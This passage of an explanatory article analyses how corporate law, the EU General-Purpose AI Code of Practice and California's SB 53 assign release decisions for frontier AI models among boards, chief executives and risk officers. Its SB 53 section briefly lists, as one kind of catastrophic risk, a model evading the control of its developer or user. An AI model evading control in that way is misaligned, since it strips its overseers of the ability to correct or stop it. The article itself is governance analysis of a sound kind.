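# Who answers for frontier AI risk in law: duties of boards, chief executives and named officers

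## Who runs an AI company, and what can the law ask of them?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2025, companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have had to set out how they govern severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Laws in California, New York and Illinois have similar requirements. Many of these requirements concern who manages the risks, who oversees that work and who checks it.

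Legal rules may constrain a company's decision about whether to release a model, or they may only ratify it. They constrain the decision if they prohibit a release that the chief executive could otherwise order, let someone block it, or impose personal penalties for it. They ratify it if they leave in place whatever division of power the company has chosen, including one that gives the chief executive the final say. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of company law.

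### Directors, officers and shareholders

A board of directors sits at the top of an American company. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of" its board. A board can have just one member, directors must be human beings, and they normally act by majority vote. In a large company the words "under the direction of" matter most, because directors meet only occasionally and leave officers to run the company day to day.

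Officers hold the executive posts: chief executive, finance chief, general counsel, perhaps a head of safety. The chief executive is the most senior and answers for operations. Delaware has few rules on officers. The company's bylaws (its internal rulebook) or a board resolution set their titles and duties, and one person may hold several offices. The sections of the Delaware Code on boards and officers do not mention a chief executive, so the chief executive's powers come from the bylaws and the board. The board can ordinarily dismiss the chief executive. Boards commonly let the chief executive choose less senior officers, and a chief executive who appoints a head of safety this way can also dismiss them.

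A board committee is one or more directors to whom the board assigns a particular kind of work, such as audit or pay. Under Delaware law, a board can give a committee any of its powers over the business, with a few exceptions such as changing the bylaws. A board could therefore give a safety committee full authority to refuse a release, or only the task of reading reports. AI companies also use the word "committee" for groups of employees who advise the chief executive and have only the powers management gives them.

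Shareholders elect the directors. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director without giving a reason. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need a reason unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, allows removal without one. The certificate can also let one class of shares elect particular directors, give one director more votes than another, or transfer board powers to other people.

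This freedom can weaken or strengthen oversight. A founder who runs the company and holds most of the votes can remove the directors who have the power to fire them, so the board has little practical authority over the chief executive. Delaware law also allows, but does not require, a company to write into its certificate that an outside body must approve each release of a powerful model.

### One board or two

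A Delaware company has a one-tier board, on which executives and outsiders sit together. The chief executive may be a member or even the chair. In a two-tier system, a management board runs the company and a separate supervisory board oversees it. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared the rules for listed companies in 52 jurisdictions at the end of 2024. It found that 24 had one-tier boards, seven had two-tier boards, 18 let companies choose between the two, and three offered several options, including a hybrid. Some countries limit the chief executive's power over a one-tier board by separating the roles of chief executive and chair. The OECD counted 14 jurisdictions that require this and 16 that recommend it.

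Germany is the standard example of a two-tier board system. The truck maker Daimler Truck tells its investors that nobody may sit on both boards, that shareholders elect half of the supervisory board, and that the supervisory board appoints and dismisses the management board. According to the Frankfurt School, a German business school, this responsibility belongs to the supervisory board alone.

Two further German rules affect how much power one executive can have. The supervisory board appoints managers for up to five years and may dismiss them early only for a grave cause, such as gross dereliction of duty. A company also may not give any member of the management board, including its chair, the power to override a majority of the board's members. A Delaware company can operate without either rule, so its chief executive may overrule every other officer and may also lose the job for no stated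 reason.

*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the EU Code's part on severe risks, uses a term meant to fit both systems, the "management body". This body sets the company's strategy and runs the business (its executive function), and oversees those who do so (its supervisory function). The two functions may fall to different people on one board or to two separate parts of the body. The term fits German companies well but American ones less closely, because most of the officers who run an American company day to day are not directors.

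### From test results to a release

A safety framework is a developer's own document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Companies began to publish them voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve companies were American or belonged to American groups, so release decisions are usually made in companies with a one-tier board.

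Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's was the ability to give significant help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic scientific education. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and safeguards for released models in eleven. Ten provided for some oversight of the framework itself, but only eight stated conditions under which the company would halt a release. This information dates from March 2025, before the EU Code was final, and companies have since revised their frameworks.

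In outline, a release decision starts with evaluators, who may be employees or hired outsiders. They test the model and try to find out everything it can do. A safety team compares the results with the thresholds and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It sends its written findings to senior managers, who approve the release, postpone it or send the model back for more work. Companies differ in who gives final approval and whether the board takes part.

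*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the controls that shape this path, including release gates, escalation and overrides. A release gate is a point that a model cannot pass without someone's approval. Escalation is how staff take a problem to people above them, and an override lets a senior person proceed despite an objection. If a company has a strict gate but broad override powers, the override powers matter more.

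The EU Code contains a similar sequence. Before putting a model on the market, the company identifies the systemic risks (the EU term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models), analyses them and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. A finding that they are acceptable is the acceptance determination. The Code assigns each of these steps to the "Signatory", meaning the company, rather than to a particular person inside it. Under the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a framework or a report on a model is "confirmed" when it has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". If a company's procedures require only the chief executive's approval, that approval would seem to be enough.

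A decision right is the power under law or company rules to approve or stop an action such as a release, and it is what matters at the end of the path. An evaluator who finds something alarming often has a duty to pass it on, but neither the knowledge nor the duty gives the evaluator a decision right.

### The three lines

The Three Lines Model, maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), is a standard way for large organisations to divide up work on risk. The first line runs the business and manages its risks as they arise. The second supplies expertise, monitors the risks and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the arrangement works and reports to the board. In an AI company, the head of research would belong to the first line, a chief risk officer to the second and a head of internal audit to the third. Of the four responsibilities in the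 EU Code, risk ownership, support and assurance largely match the three lines, and the fourth, risk oversight, belongs to the board.

Internal audit is more independent of the chief executive than the second line is. In an earlier text of its model, the IIA wrote that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and some financial regulators require a similar arrangement, but the job remains part of management. For internal audit, the board hires and fires the head, approves the plan and budget, and can meet the head without managers present. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) announced a new text of the model in July 2026, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that it keeps the core structure.

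Internal auditors stay independent by not making management decisions. If they approved releases, they would later have to audit their own approvals. Under the three lines model, the second line can challenge decisions and the third, internal audit, can report on them, but the model doesn't require either to have a veto. The model is a way of getting reliable information to the board. The board decides how to act on that information, and it may do very little if the chief executive controls the board's seats.

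Internal audit could still be useful to an AI company. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that it could identify ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He concedes that it adds friction, that its value depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practice, and that senior management can capture it. Capture is the most awkward objection here, because captured auditors would tell the board what the chief executive would have told it anyway.

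The pace of releases also makes auditing difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would cover about three models that were already out. They also found little evidence, in late 2025, that outside checks on AI companies went beyond particular models and security systems to examine how the whole company is governed. Checks at that level would show whether a release gate is still enforced when a senior executive pushes against it.

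### What a law can do

Lawmakers who want to influence all this have four tools.

1. They can require that a role exist. In Delaware, one officer must have the duty of recording the meetings of shareholders and directors.
2. They can require that someone be informed. A company that has signed the EU Code must give the EU's AI Office its report on a new model by the time the model goes on the market.
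3. They can give someone the power to stop a decision. A German company may lend money to a member of its management board only if the supervisory board has agreed.
4. They can punish a person. Germany bars anyone convicted of deliberately failing to file for insolvency from sitting on a management board for five years.

These tools differ greatly in strength. The officer who keeps Delaware minutes can properly record a reckless decision but has no power to prevent it. The AI Office may receive its report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and already has an interim report. The report only notifies the Office, and the company does not have to wait for a reply. The information can prompt someone who has other powers to use them, but the reporting duty does not create those powers.

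Under the German loan rule, if the company lends the money without the supervisory board's consent, the borrower must repay it at once unless the board later approves the loan. A model is harder to recall than a loan, especially once outsiders have downloaded it, so a power to stop a release is much more useful before the release than after it.

Entity liability penalises the company, and its shareholders ultimately bear the cost. A chief executive who expects a model to earn more than the fine has a reason to release it and let the company pay. Personal liability falls on an individual director, officer or manager, as damages, a fine, a ban from office or, at the extreme, prison. It affects the person who decides directly, although companies can soften it by buying insurance for their managers. German law limits this protection by requiring a management board member to bear at least a tenth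 of the damage personally, up to a cap that must be at least one and a half times the member's fixed annual pay.

A veto lets a second person stop a chief executive who is determined to go ahead. A personal penalty leaves the chief executive free to go ahead but gives them a reason not to, provided that someone is likely to enforce it. But a safety officer who can veto a release will hesitate to do so if the chief executive can dismiss them.

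Four questions therefore decide whether a rule constrains a chief executive or ratifies the power that he or she already has:

- Does the rule name someone, by post or by function, or does it address only the company?
- Does it give anyone other than the chief executive the power to stop a release?
- Does it protect that person from dismissal by the chief executive?
- Does it attach consequences to individuals, and not only to the company?

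The questions are not equally important. A yes to the first alone shows only who holds which role. If the answers to the second and third are both yes, a release can be blocked even when the chief executive wants it to go ahead. If the answer to the fourth is yes, the chief executive may be penalised for a release that should have been blocked.

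## What does the EU Code of Practice require of boards and executives?

### The Code's place in EU law

The EU's AI Act places its duties on companies and barely regulates their internal organisation. Article 55 applies to the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 does not mention boards, chief executives or any other officer. The closest the Act comes is Recital 114, which gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of a risk-management policy, but recitals explain a law and impose no duties.

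The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses the role of boards and executives. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security concerns models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

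Signing the Code simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, such as a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code therefore also affects companies that haven't signed it, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* likewise describes it as informing the Commission's view of the alternatives they choose.

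Signing the Code does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, Article 55(2) only lets companies "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance. The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies, for harmonised standards, which are technical standards published in the EU's Official Journal. A law firm's note, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), gives the same reading, and the Code's objectives, in Zacherl's online copy, warn that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstated the protection when it wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers a presumption of conformity. CSIS's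 *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, written at the time of the first draft, probably gave the best description when it said that the effects would be similar to a presumption but the drafters could not legally use the term.

The Code's legal standing has since weakened slightly. The Commission could previously give a code "general validity" across the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, removed this power on the ground that codes "have limited legal effect". The AI Office could therefore find that a company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55 even if the company had followed all the Code's provisions on board committees and risk officers.

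The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Who signed, and on whose authority

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

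A signatory must follow the safety chapter only if it has a model that poses systemic risk under the Act or volunteers another of its models, so the number of signatories doesn't show how many companies must follow it. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting assumed that the Act's systemic-risk duties would cover only 5 to 15 providers. The Berlin think tank interface estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models already exceeded the Act's computing threshold, and the chairs expected hundreds to do so within a few years unless the Commission changed the threshold.

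In its FAQ, the Commission asks that someone with authority to bind the company, "e.g. a senior executive", sign the Code. Unless a company's own rules require a board vote, its chief executive can therefore commit it to the Code. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the chief executive might have the authority to make that decision too. After withdrawing, the company would lose the easier treatment that signatories receive and Article 55 would still apply, but the company would no longer be committed to the Code's specific rules on boards, risk officers and release decisions.

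### Four responsibilities

The rules on roles are in Commitment 8, which has three measures. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". The copy of the Code kept by the Future of Life Institute lists four that every signatory must include:

- **Risk oversight** means overseeing the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.
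- **Risk ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including those processes and the response to serious incidents.
- **Risk support and monitoring** means helping the risk owners with the processes and keeping watch over them.
- **Risk assurance** means giving the overseers internal and, where appropriate, external assurance that the processes are adequate.

The company must allocate these responsibilities across five levels, in a way that suits its structure and complexity. The top level is the management body in its supervisory function (in an American company, the board acting as overseer) or "another suitable independent body". The next two are the management body in its executive function and the operational teams. The last two, included only "if available", are internal assurance providers, such as an audit department, and external ones, such as outside auditors. The company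 must describe how it has allocated the responsibilities in its safety framework, which goes to the AI Office.

Measure 8.1 strictly requires only this. Words such as "clear" and "suitable" leave a lot of room for interpretation, so the Code includes a safe harbour. It describes a fuller arrangement, and a company that adopts all of it, as appropriate for the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. This presumption covers only Measure 8.1 and is separate from the presumption of conformity that the Act reserves for standards. Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, the next size up, get some relief.

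| Responsibility | Who holds it under the safe harbour | Relief for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One member of the supervisory function may have the main responsibility |
| Risk ownership | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product | None |
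| Risk support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run those activities | At least one executive has the task |
| Risk assurance | A head of internal audit, a sub-committee or a similar party, with an internal audit function or equivalent and outside help as appropriate | The supervisory function periodically assesses the processes itself |

Making the head of research or product responsible for the risks of a model that he or she wants to release follows the three lines model's reasoning that the people who run an activity know most about its dangers and can change it soonest. A head of research can change how a model is trained, which a risk officer can only request. These executives must also assign duties to the managers of particular research areas or products.

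Risk owners may judge their own work too kindly, so the safe harbour separates the monitoring officer from the business. The Code gives "Chief Risk Officer" and "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as example titles. In the firmest sentence of Commitment 8, it says that whoever holds the post "must not also be responsible for" research, product development or other core activities that may produce systemic risk. This seems to exclude the chief executive, who is responsible for research and product along with everything else. But the Code does not specify whom the monitoring officer reports to, so an officer who reports to the chief executive, or even to the head of product, would satisfy the wording.

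The rule is also weaker than "must not" suggests, because it is a condition of the safe harbour and not of Measure 8.1 itself. A company could let its head of research both own and monitor the risks, and argue that this suited its structure. It would not automatically be in breach, but it would struggle to persuade the AI Office, because the measure treats ownership and monitoring as different responsibilities and the drafters plainly preferred to keep them apart.

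The rule is less clear for smaller companies. Under the sentence on relief, they need at least one executive "tasked with" support and monitoring, but the sentence does not repeat the separation rule. The most natural reading is that a small company may let one person do both jobs, as a start-up with three executives would probably have to. But the relief depends on the size of the company, and a company with few employees can still train a model that poses systemic risk. In that case, any requirement to separate the two jobs would have to come from the condition that the arrangement be appropriate for the risks.

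### How well the roles fit an American company

The Code shares much of its vocabulary with EU banking law. Its glossary requires the management body to be "a corporate organ appointed pursuant to national law", which suits a German company with two boards. If the monitoring officer of such a company sat on its management board, the supervisory board could dismiss that person early only for a grave cause, a protection the Code does not provide.

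A Delaware company has one such organ, its board of directors. Read literally, the safe harbour would require the monitoring officer and the heads of research and product to sit on that board. But the Code's examples include vice presidents, who rarely sit on American boards, so the drafters presumably meant the senior management team. On that reading, the monitoring officer is an ordinary executive whom the chief executive may be free to hire and dismiss.

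A company may give the oversight role to a board committee or to a "suitable independent body (such as a council or board)". The second option accommodates companies with unusual structures, such as a foundation or trust above the board, but it also allows weaker arrangements. Members of a board committee are directors with legal duties, whereas an outside council might only have the power to give advice. The glossary defines "independent external", for evaluators, as free from financial, operational and management dependence on the company, but it does not define "independent" for an oversight body or bar the chief executive from choosing the council's members.

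Even the board committee might not be very independent. A committee that belongs to the supervisory function should consist mainly of people who do not run the company, but the Code sets no minimum number of outside directors and does not expressly bar the chief executive from serving on it. The Code also leaves shareholders' voting rights unchanged, so a founder with a majority of the votes could still remove the committee's members.

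The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets Commitment 8 to help companies apply it. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The report combines a legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist for companies. One of the principles it applies is *effet utile*, which means reading an EU rule so that it has a practical effect. That should favour monitors and overseers who can influence decisions, but it would be a stretch to use a principle of interpretation to derive a veto that the drafters did not write.

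### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management body to oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1, because an officer without staff cannot monitor much. This is the closest the Code comes to giving the board itself a task. Directors who never ask whether the safety team has enough computing power for its tests would be neglecting oversight that the company has promised they will provide.

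The amount of resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks", which is vague, but an appendix on model evaluations gives the board some benchmarks. Evaluators should have enough computing power for long test runs and repeats, and access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, because these show most clearly what it can do. The appendix also suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods. A chief executive who allowed evaluators only a week before a launch would have to explain why four weeks were unnecessary, but an explanation might be enough, since the figure is an example and not a minimum.

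Measure 8.3, on risk culture, requires the company to take appropriate measures to ensure that people with risk responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. The Code's signs of a healthy culture include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, room to challenge decisions, "sufficient independence" for the staff who assess risks, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which employees report that they feel able to raise concerns.

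The most concrete item on the list is a promise not to retaliate through dismissal, demotion, legal action or bad performance reviews. It protects people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. A monitoring officer who went to the AI Office could invoke it, but one who was dismissed for telling the chief executive that a model was too dangerous to release would have less support, because the item concerns disclosure outside the company. The promise is also one example in a list joined by "and/or", so a company might follow Measure 8.3 without adopting it.

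EU whistleblower law applies alongside the Code and may give stronger protection, but the chairs of the safety chapter thought that law inadequate. In a statement accompanying the final text, they asked the AI Office to set up its own channel for disclosures about AI, with the option to remain anonymous.

### How a company decides to go ahead

Commitment 8 distributes the work. The decision to release a model comes under Commitment 4, and most of the Code's practical force lies there.

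Measure 4.1 requires the company to set out in its safety framework the criteria it will use to judge whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For each systemic risk, it normally defines measurable tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain how it will use the tiers and justify the method. When it applies the criteria to a model, it must add a safety margin for error, because tests can understate what the model can do and users may find ways around the safeguards.

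Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with the development, release or use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they have not, or if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must hold back the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, as necessary. They must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before they continue. The glossary's definition of "use" includes a company's own use of a model, so in principle the rule covers a model used only inside the company to write its code or do its research.

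Without the Code, a chief executive could release a model for commercial reasons despite a finding that it posed an unacceptable risk. A signatory that did so would break Measure 4.2. Its chief executive would need a finding that the risks were acceptable, so it matters a great deal who makes that finding.

The Code leaves the company as a whole to decide whether the risks are acceptable. It does not require a board vote, the monitoring officer's agreement or a decision by someone outside the business. One could argue from the wording, however, that the decision belongs to the monitoring officer rather than the chief executive. Under the safe harbour, that officer's job includes "conducting risk assessments", and the glossary defines "systemic risk assessment" to include the acceptance determination. Because the company may not proceed unless the risks are found acceptable, this reading would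 in effect give a veto to an officer independent of research and product.

This argument probably goes too far, although the Code's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose gives it some support. If the drafters had wanted to give a single officer the power to stop a release, they would most likely have said so. The same measure makes the risk owners responsible for managing the "assessment and mitigation processes", which include the acceptance determination, and describes the monitoring officer's role as support. A company can also comply with Measure 8.1 without the safe harbour.

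A second weak point is that companies can change their criteria for acceptable risk. CSET acknowledged that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk, but considered it an important check that they must choose it in advance and so "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly" before a release. A company must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, so the Office should have the document about a week before the release. But Measure 1.3 lets companies update the framework as appropriate. An update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why, and the AI Office receives it within five business days of confirmation.

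Suppose tests in the final days before a launch put a model in a tier for which the company lacks the necessary safeguards. Without outside approval, the company could redraw the tier, confirm the new version of the framework and release the model before the AI Office saw the changelog. Arguably, the two-week deadline also applies to the new version, though the Code does not make this explicit. The company would still have to justify the new criteria and keep the framework at the state of the art, and such a conveniently timed change would look bad.

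A new version of the framework is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. Under Measure 1.1, the company must describe in the framework how it will determine that an update is confirmed, so the AI Office can learn whether a change needs approval from the board or only from the chief executive.

These procedures gain some force once the company has written them into its framework, because Measure 1.2 requires signatories to carry out the processes in their frameworks. If a framework requires the board's safety committee to approve every release, a chief executive who bypasses the committee puts the company in breach of the Code as well as its internal rules. This makes it harder to depart from the existing division of power without notice. But the Code accepts nearly any division that the company describes openly, including one that leaves release decisions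 to the chief executive.

### What the AI Office gets to see

Before it puts a model on the market, the company must write a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must give a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe "how the decision to proceed" was made and whether input from outside evaluators or other external actors informed it. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

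This makes it harder to approve a release without scrutiny. Someone has to sign off on an argument that specialists at the AI Office may read, and the company cannot leave out embarrassing passages as it could in a public document. Under Measure 10.1, the company must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment and show them to the Office on request. If the chief executive overruled the monitoring officer, an honest description of the decision would have to mention it. However, the Code does not expressly require companies to record dissent, and a company could describe a contested decision by saying only that senior management reviewed the evidence.

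Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, goes further, arguing that the Office lacks a crucial kind of evidence. Developers decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing, she writes, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat too strong for signatories, who have to justify their criteria and explain the decision to proceed. But she is right about many of the smaller, earlier choices. A team that stops looking for dangerous abilities after two weeks has influenced the outcome, and the developer might justify its decision using the tests it did run without ever mentioning when the team stopped.

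GovAI found a similar gap in its work on biological risks. Companies have wide discretion in how they evaluate and document these risks, and the AI Office has limited visibility into how they escalate and respond to worrying findings. An evaluator's concern could therefore never reach an executive, and the Office might not notice.

The public sees far less than the AI Office. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a model report must cover the assessment results and the safeguards, but it doesn't have to include who decided to release the model. A shareholder or journalist may therefore be unable to tell whether a board committee examined the decision.

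Companies must also assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They must do this at least every 12 months from a model's release, or sooner if there are grounds for concern. The assessment must include any departures from the framework and the reasons for them, which should cover cases where an executive skipped a step. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the framework and its updates but does not mention these assessments. The Code suggests that a small company's board might approve the assessment, but it makes no such suggestion for large companies, whose boards would presumably hear about departures through the assurance role.

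### How much room the chief executive keeps

The safety chapter covers the chief executive, the person most likely to decide on a release, only as one member of the management body in its executive function. It does not use the words "chief executive".

Suppose the founder of an American signatory is its chief executive and holds most of the votes. The company sets up a board committee of two directors to oversee systemic risk. The head of research owns the risks, a vice president for safety monitors them and reports to the founder, and the head of internal audit reports to the committee. Under the company's framework, the founder decides whether risks are acceptable after hearing from the vice president. This company appears to meet every condition of the safe harbour. If the vice president advises against a release, the founder can still find the risks acceptable and go ahead. The vice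 president cannot stop the release, and neither can the committee unless the board has given it that power. The founder may then dismiss the vice president, subject to whistleblower law and the employment contract.

The founder would still have to comply with the substance of Measure 4.1, which requires the determination to take account of the evidence from the risk assessment and apply the company's own criteria with an appropriate safety margin. If the tests plainly put the model in a forbidden tier, simply asserting that the risks are acceptable would break the Code, whoever made the decision. The founder would have the most discretion where the evidence is ambiguous, for example where the result depends on how well a new safeguard will hold up. The evidence will probably be ambiguous for many frontier releases, because neither the tests nor the safeguards are fully reliable.

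So the Code constrains what the company may do with a model more than who may decide. It prohibits a release that the company itself has found unacceptable, and it requires the company to give reasons to a regulator that can act on them. It mostly accepts the company's existing internal distribution of power. A cautious board could use Commitment 8 to demand a strong committee and a risk officer whom only the board can dismiss, but a passive board could adopt the same titles without changing the chief executive's authority. The company bears the consequences of a breach, including fines.

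### From the first draft to the final text

The drafting process helps to explain this result. Internal governance was on the agenda from the beginning. In its response to the 2024 consultation, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, listed "internal risk management and governance" as one of four topics on which the AI Office sought views. The first full draft appeared in November 2024, with boxes of open questions throughout. It already called for a safety framework and required companies to define a level of risk that would be "intolerable" without safeguards and to stay below it.

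A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaced this with a test of acceptability. Companies would compare each risk with tiers set in advance and assess whether it was acceptable, taking into account the risk that remained after safeguards. The corresponding measure in the final Code adds the safety margin.

The second draft also proposed numerical performance indicators. One was a target that 80% of evaluations for the highest risk tier be state of the art. Another was that the engineering hours a company spends on drawing out a model's full abilities in tests for the gravest risks should equal 75% of the hours it puts into its largest internal project outside safety. A director could have asked the chief executive for that figure and compared it with the target. The final text has no such indicators and relies on the word "appropriate". According to CADE's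 *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission noticed the lack of formal indicators when it assessed the Code but considered the reporting commitments adequate for now.

The final Code also changed when companies must assess risks. The second draft would have required them to assess systemic risks, and reduce them if necessary, before deploying a model "internally or externally". The final Code requires the full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, with lighter tests during development. Measure 4.2 still forbids a company to use a model without finding its risks acceptable, but the Code no longer sets a fixed point for the full assessment before internal use. This gives executives more freedom over models that they deploy only inside the company.

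The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March. The drafters had received several hundred written submissions in each round, and they took further comments through a survey, working groups and workshops for providers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the draft's 16 safety and security commitments with what leading companies already did or promised. The final safety and security chapter has ten commitments, but this doesn't necessarily mean fewer duties, because drafters can merge them. For example, the promise not to retaliate is now one of the indicators of a healthy risk culture.

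The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that industry found the Code too restrictive, while civil society groups found it too deferential to companies. Brando Benifei, an MEP who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, pointed to the concessions that providers had won. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the companies' involvement as a strength: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs".

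The drafters had some reason to accommodate companies. The code is voluntary, and a strict rule on who may approve a release might have deterred companies whose chief executives hold that power from signing. Article 55 also gave the drafters little basis for such a rule, because it regulates models and their risks rather than the powers of company boards. The chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

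The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and can issue guidance between reviews. If it proposes an update, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new text. A stricter Commitment 8 that gave the monitoring officer a veto or protection against dismissal would therefore need the consent of the companies it would bind.

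## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require of company leaders?

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since September 2025 apply to any developer that meets their thresholds. California's came first. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, its governor called it a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have since copied most of its wording. The three laws are much less specific than the Code about who inside a company should do what. A California bill vetoed in 2024 and the first version of New York's law would have required companies to put senior people in charge of compliance, but neither requirement survived.

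### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's official text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Operations used in any later fine-tuning count towards the total.

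Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with less revenue is exempt from these duties even if its model is very large, but it must still publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

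Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
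- evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators. Only two of the ten directly concern how the company makes and carries out its decisions.

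The framework must cover "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company, so the company must explain how test results and safeguards enter into a release decision. It may choose anyone as the reviewer, including the chief executive, and the law does not require the reviewer's approval. Unless the framework forbids it, the chief executive could read alarming results and release the model anyway. Covering internal use is helpful because companies may use a new model in their own research long before customers see it.

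The other is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". This concerns whether the company follows its framework, not whether it makes good decisions. A board safety committee would qualify, and a compliance manager who checks once a year that staff ran the tests probably would too.

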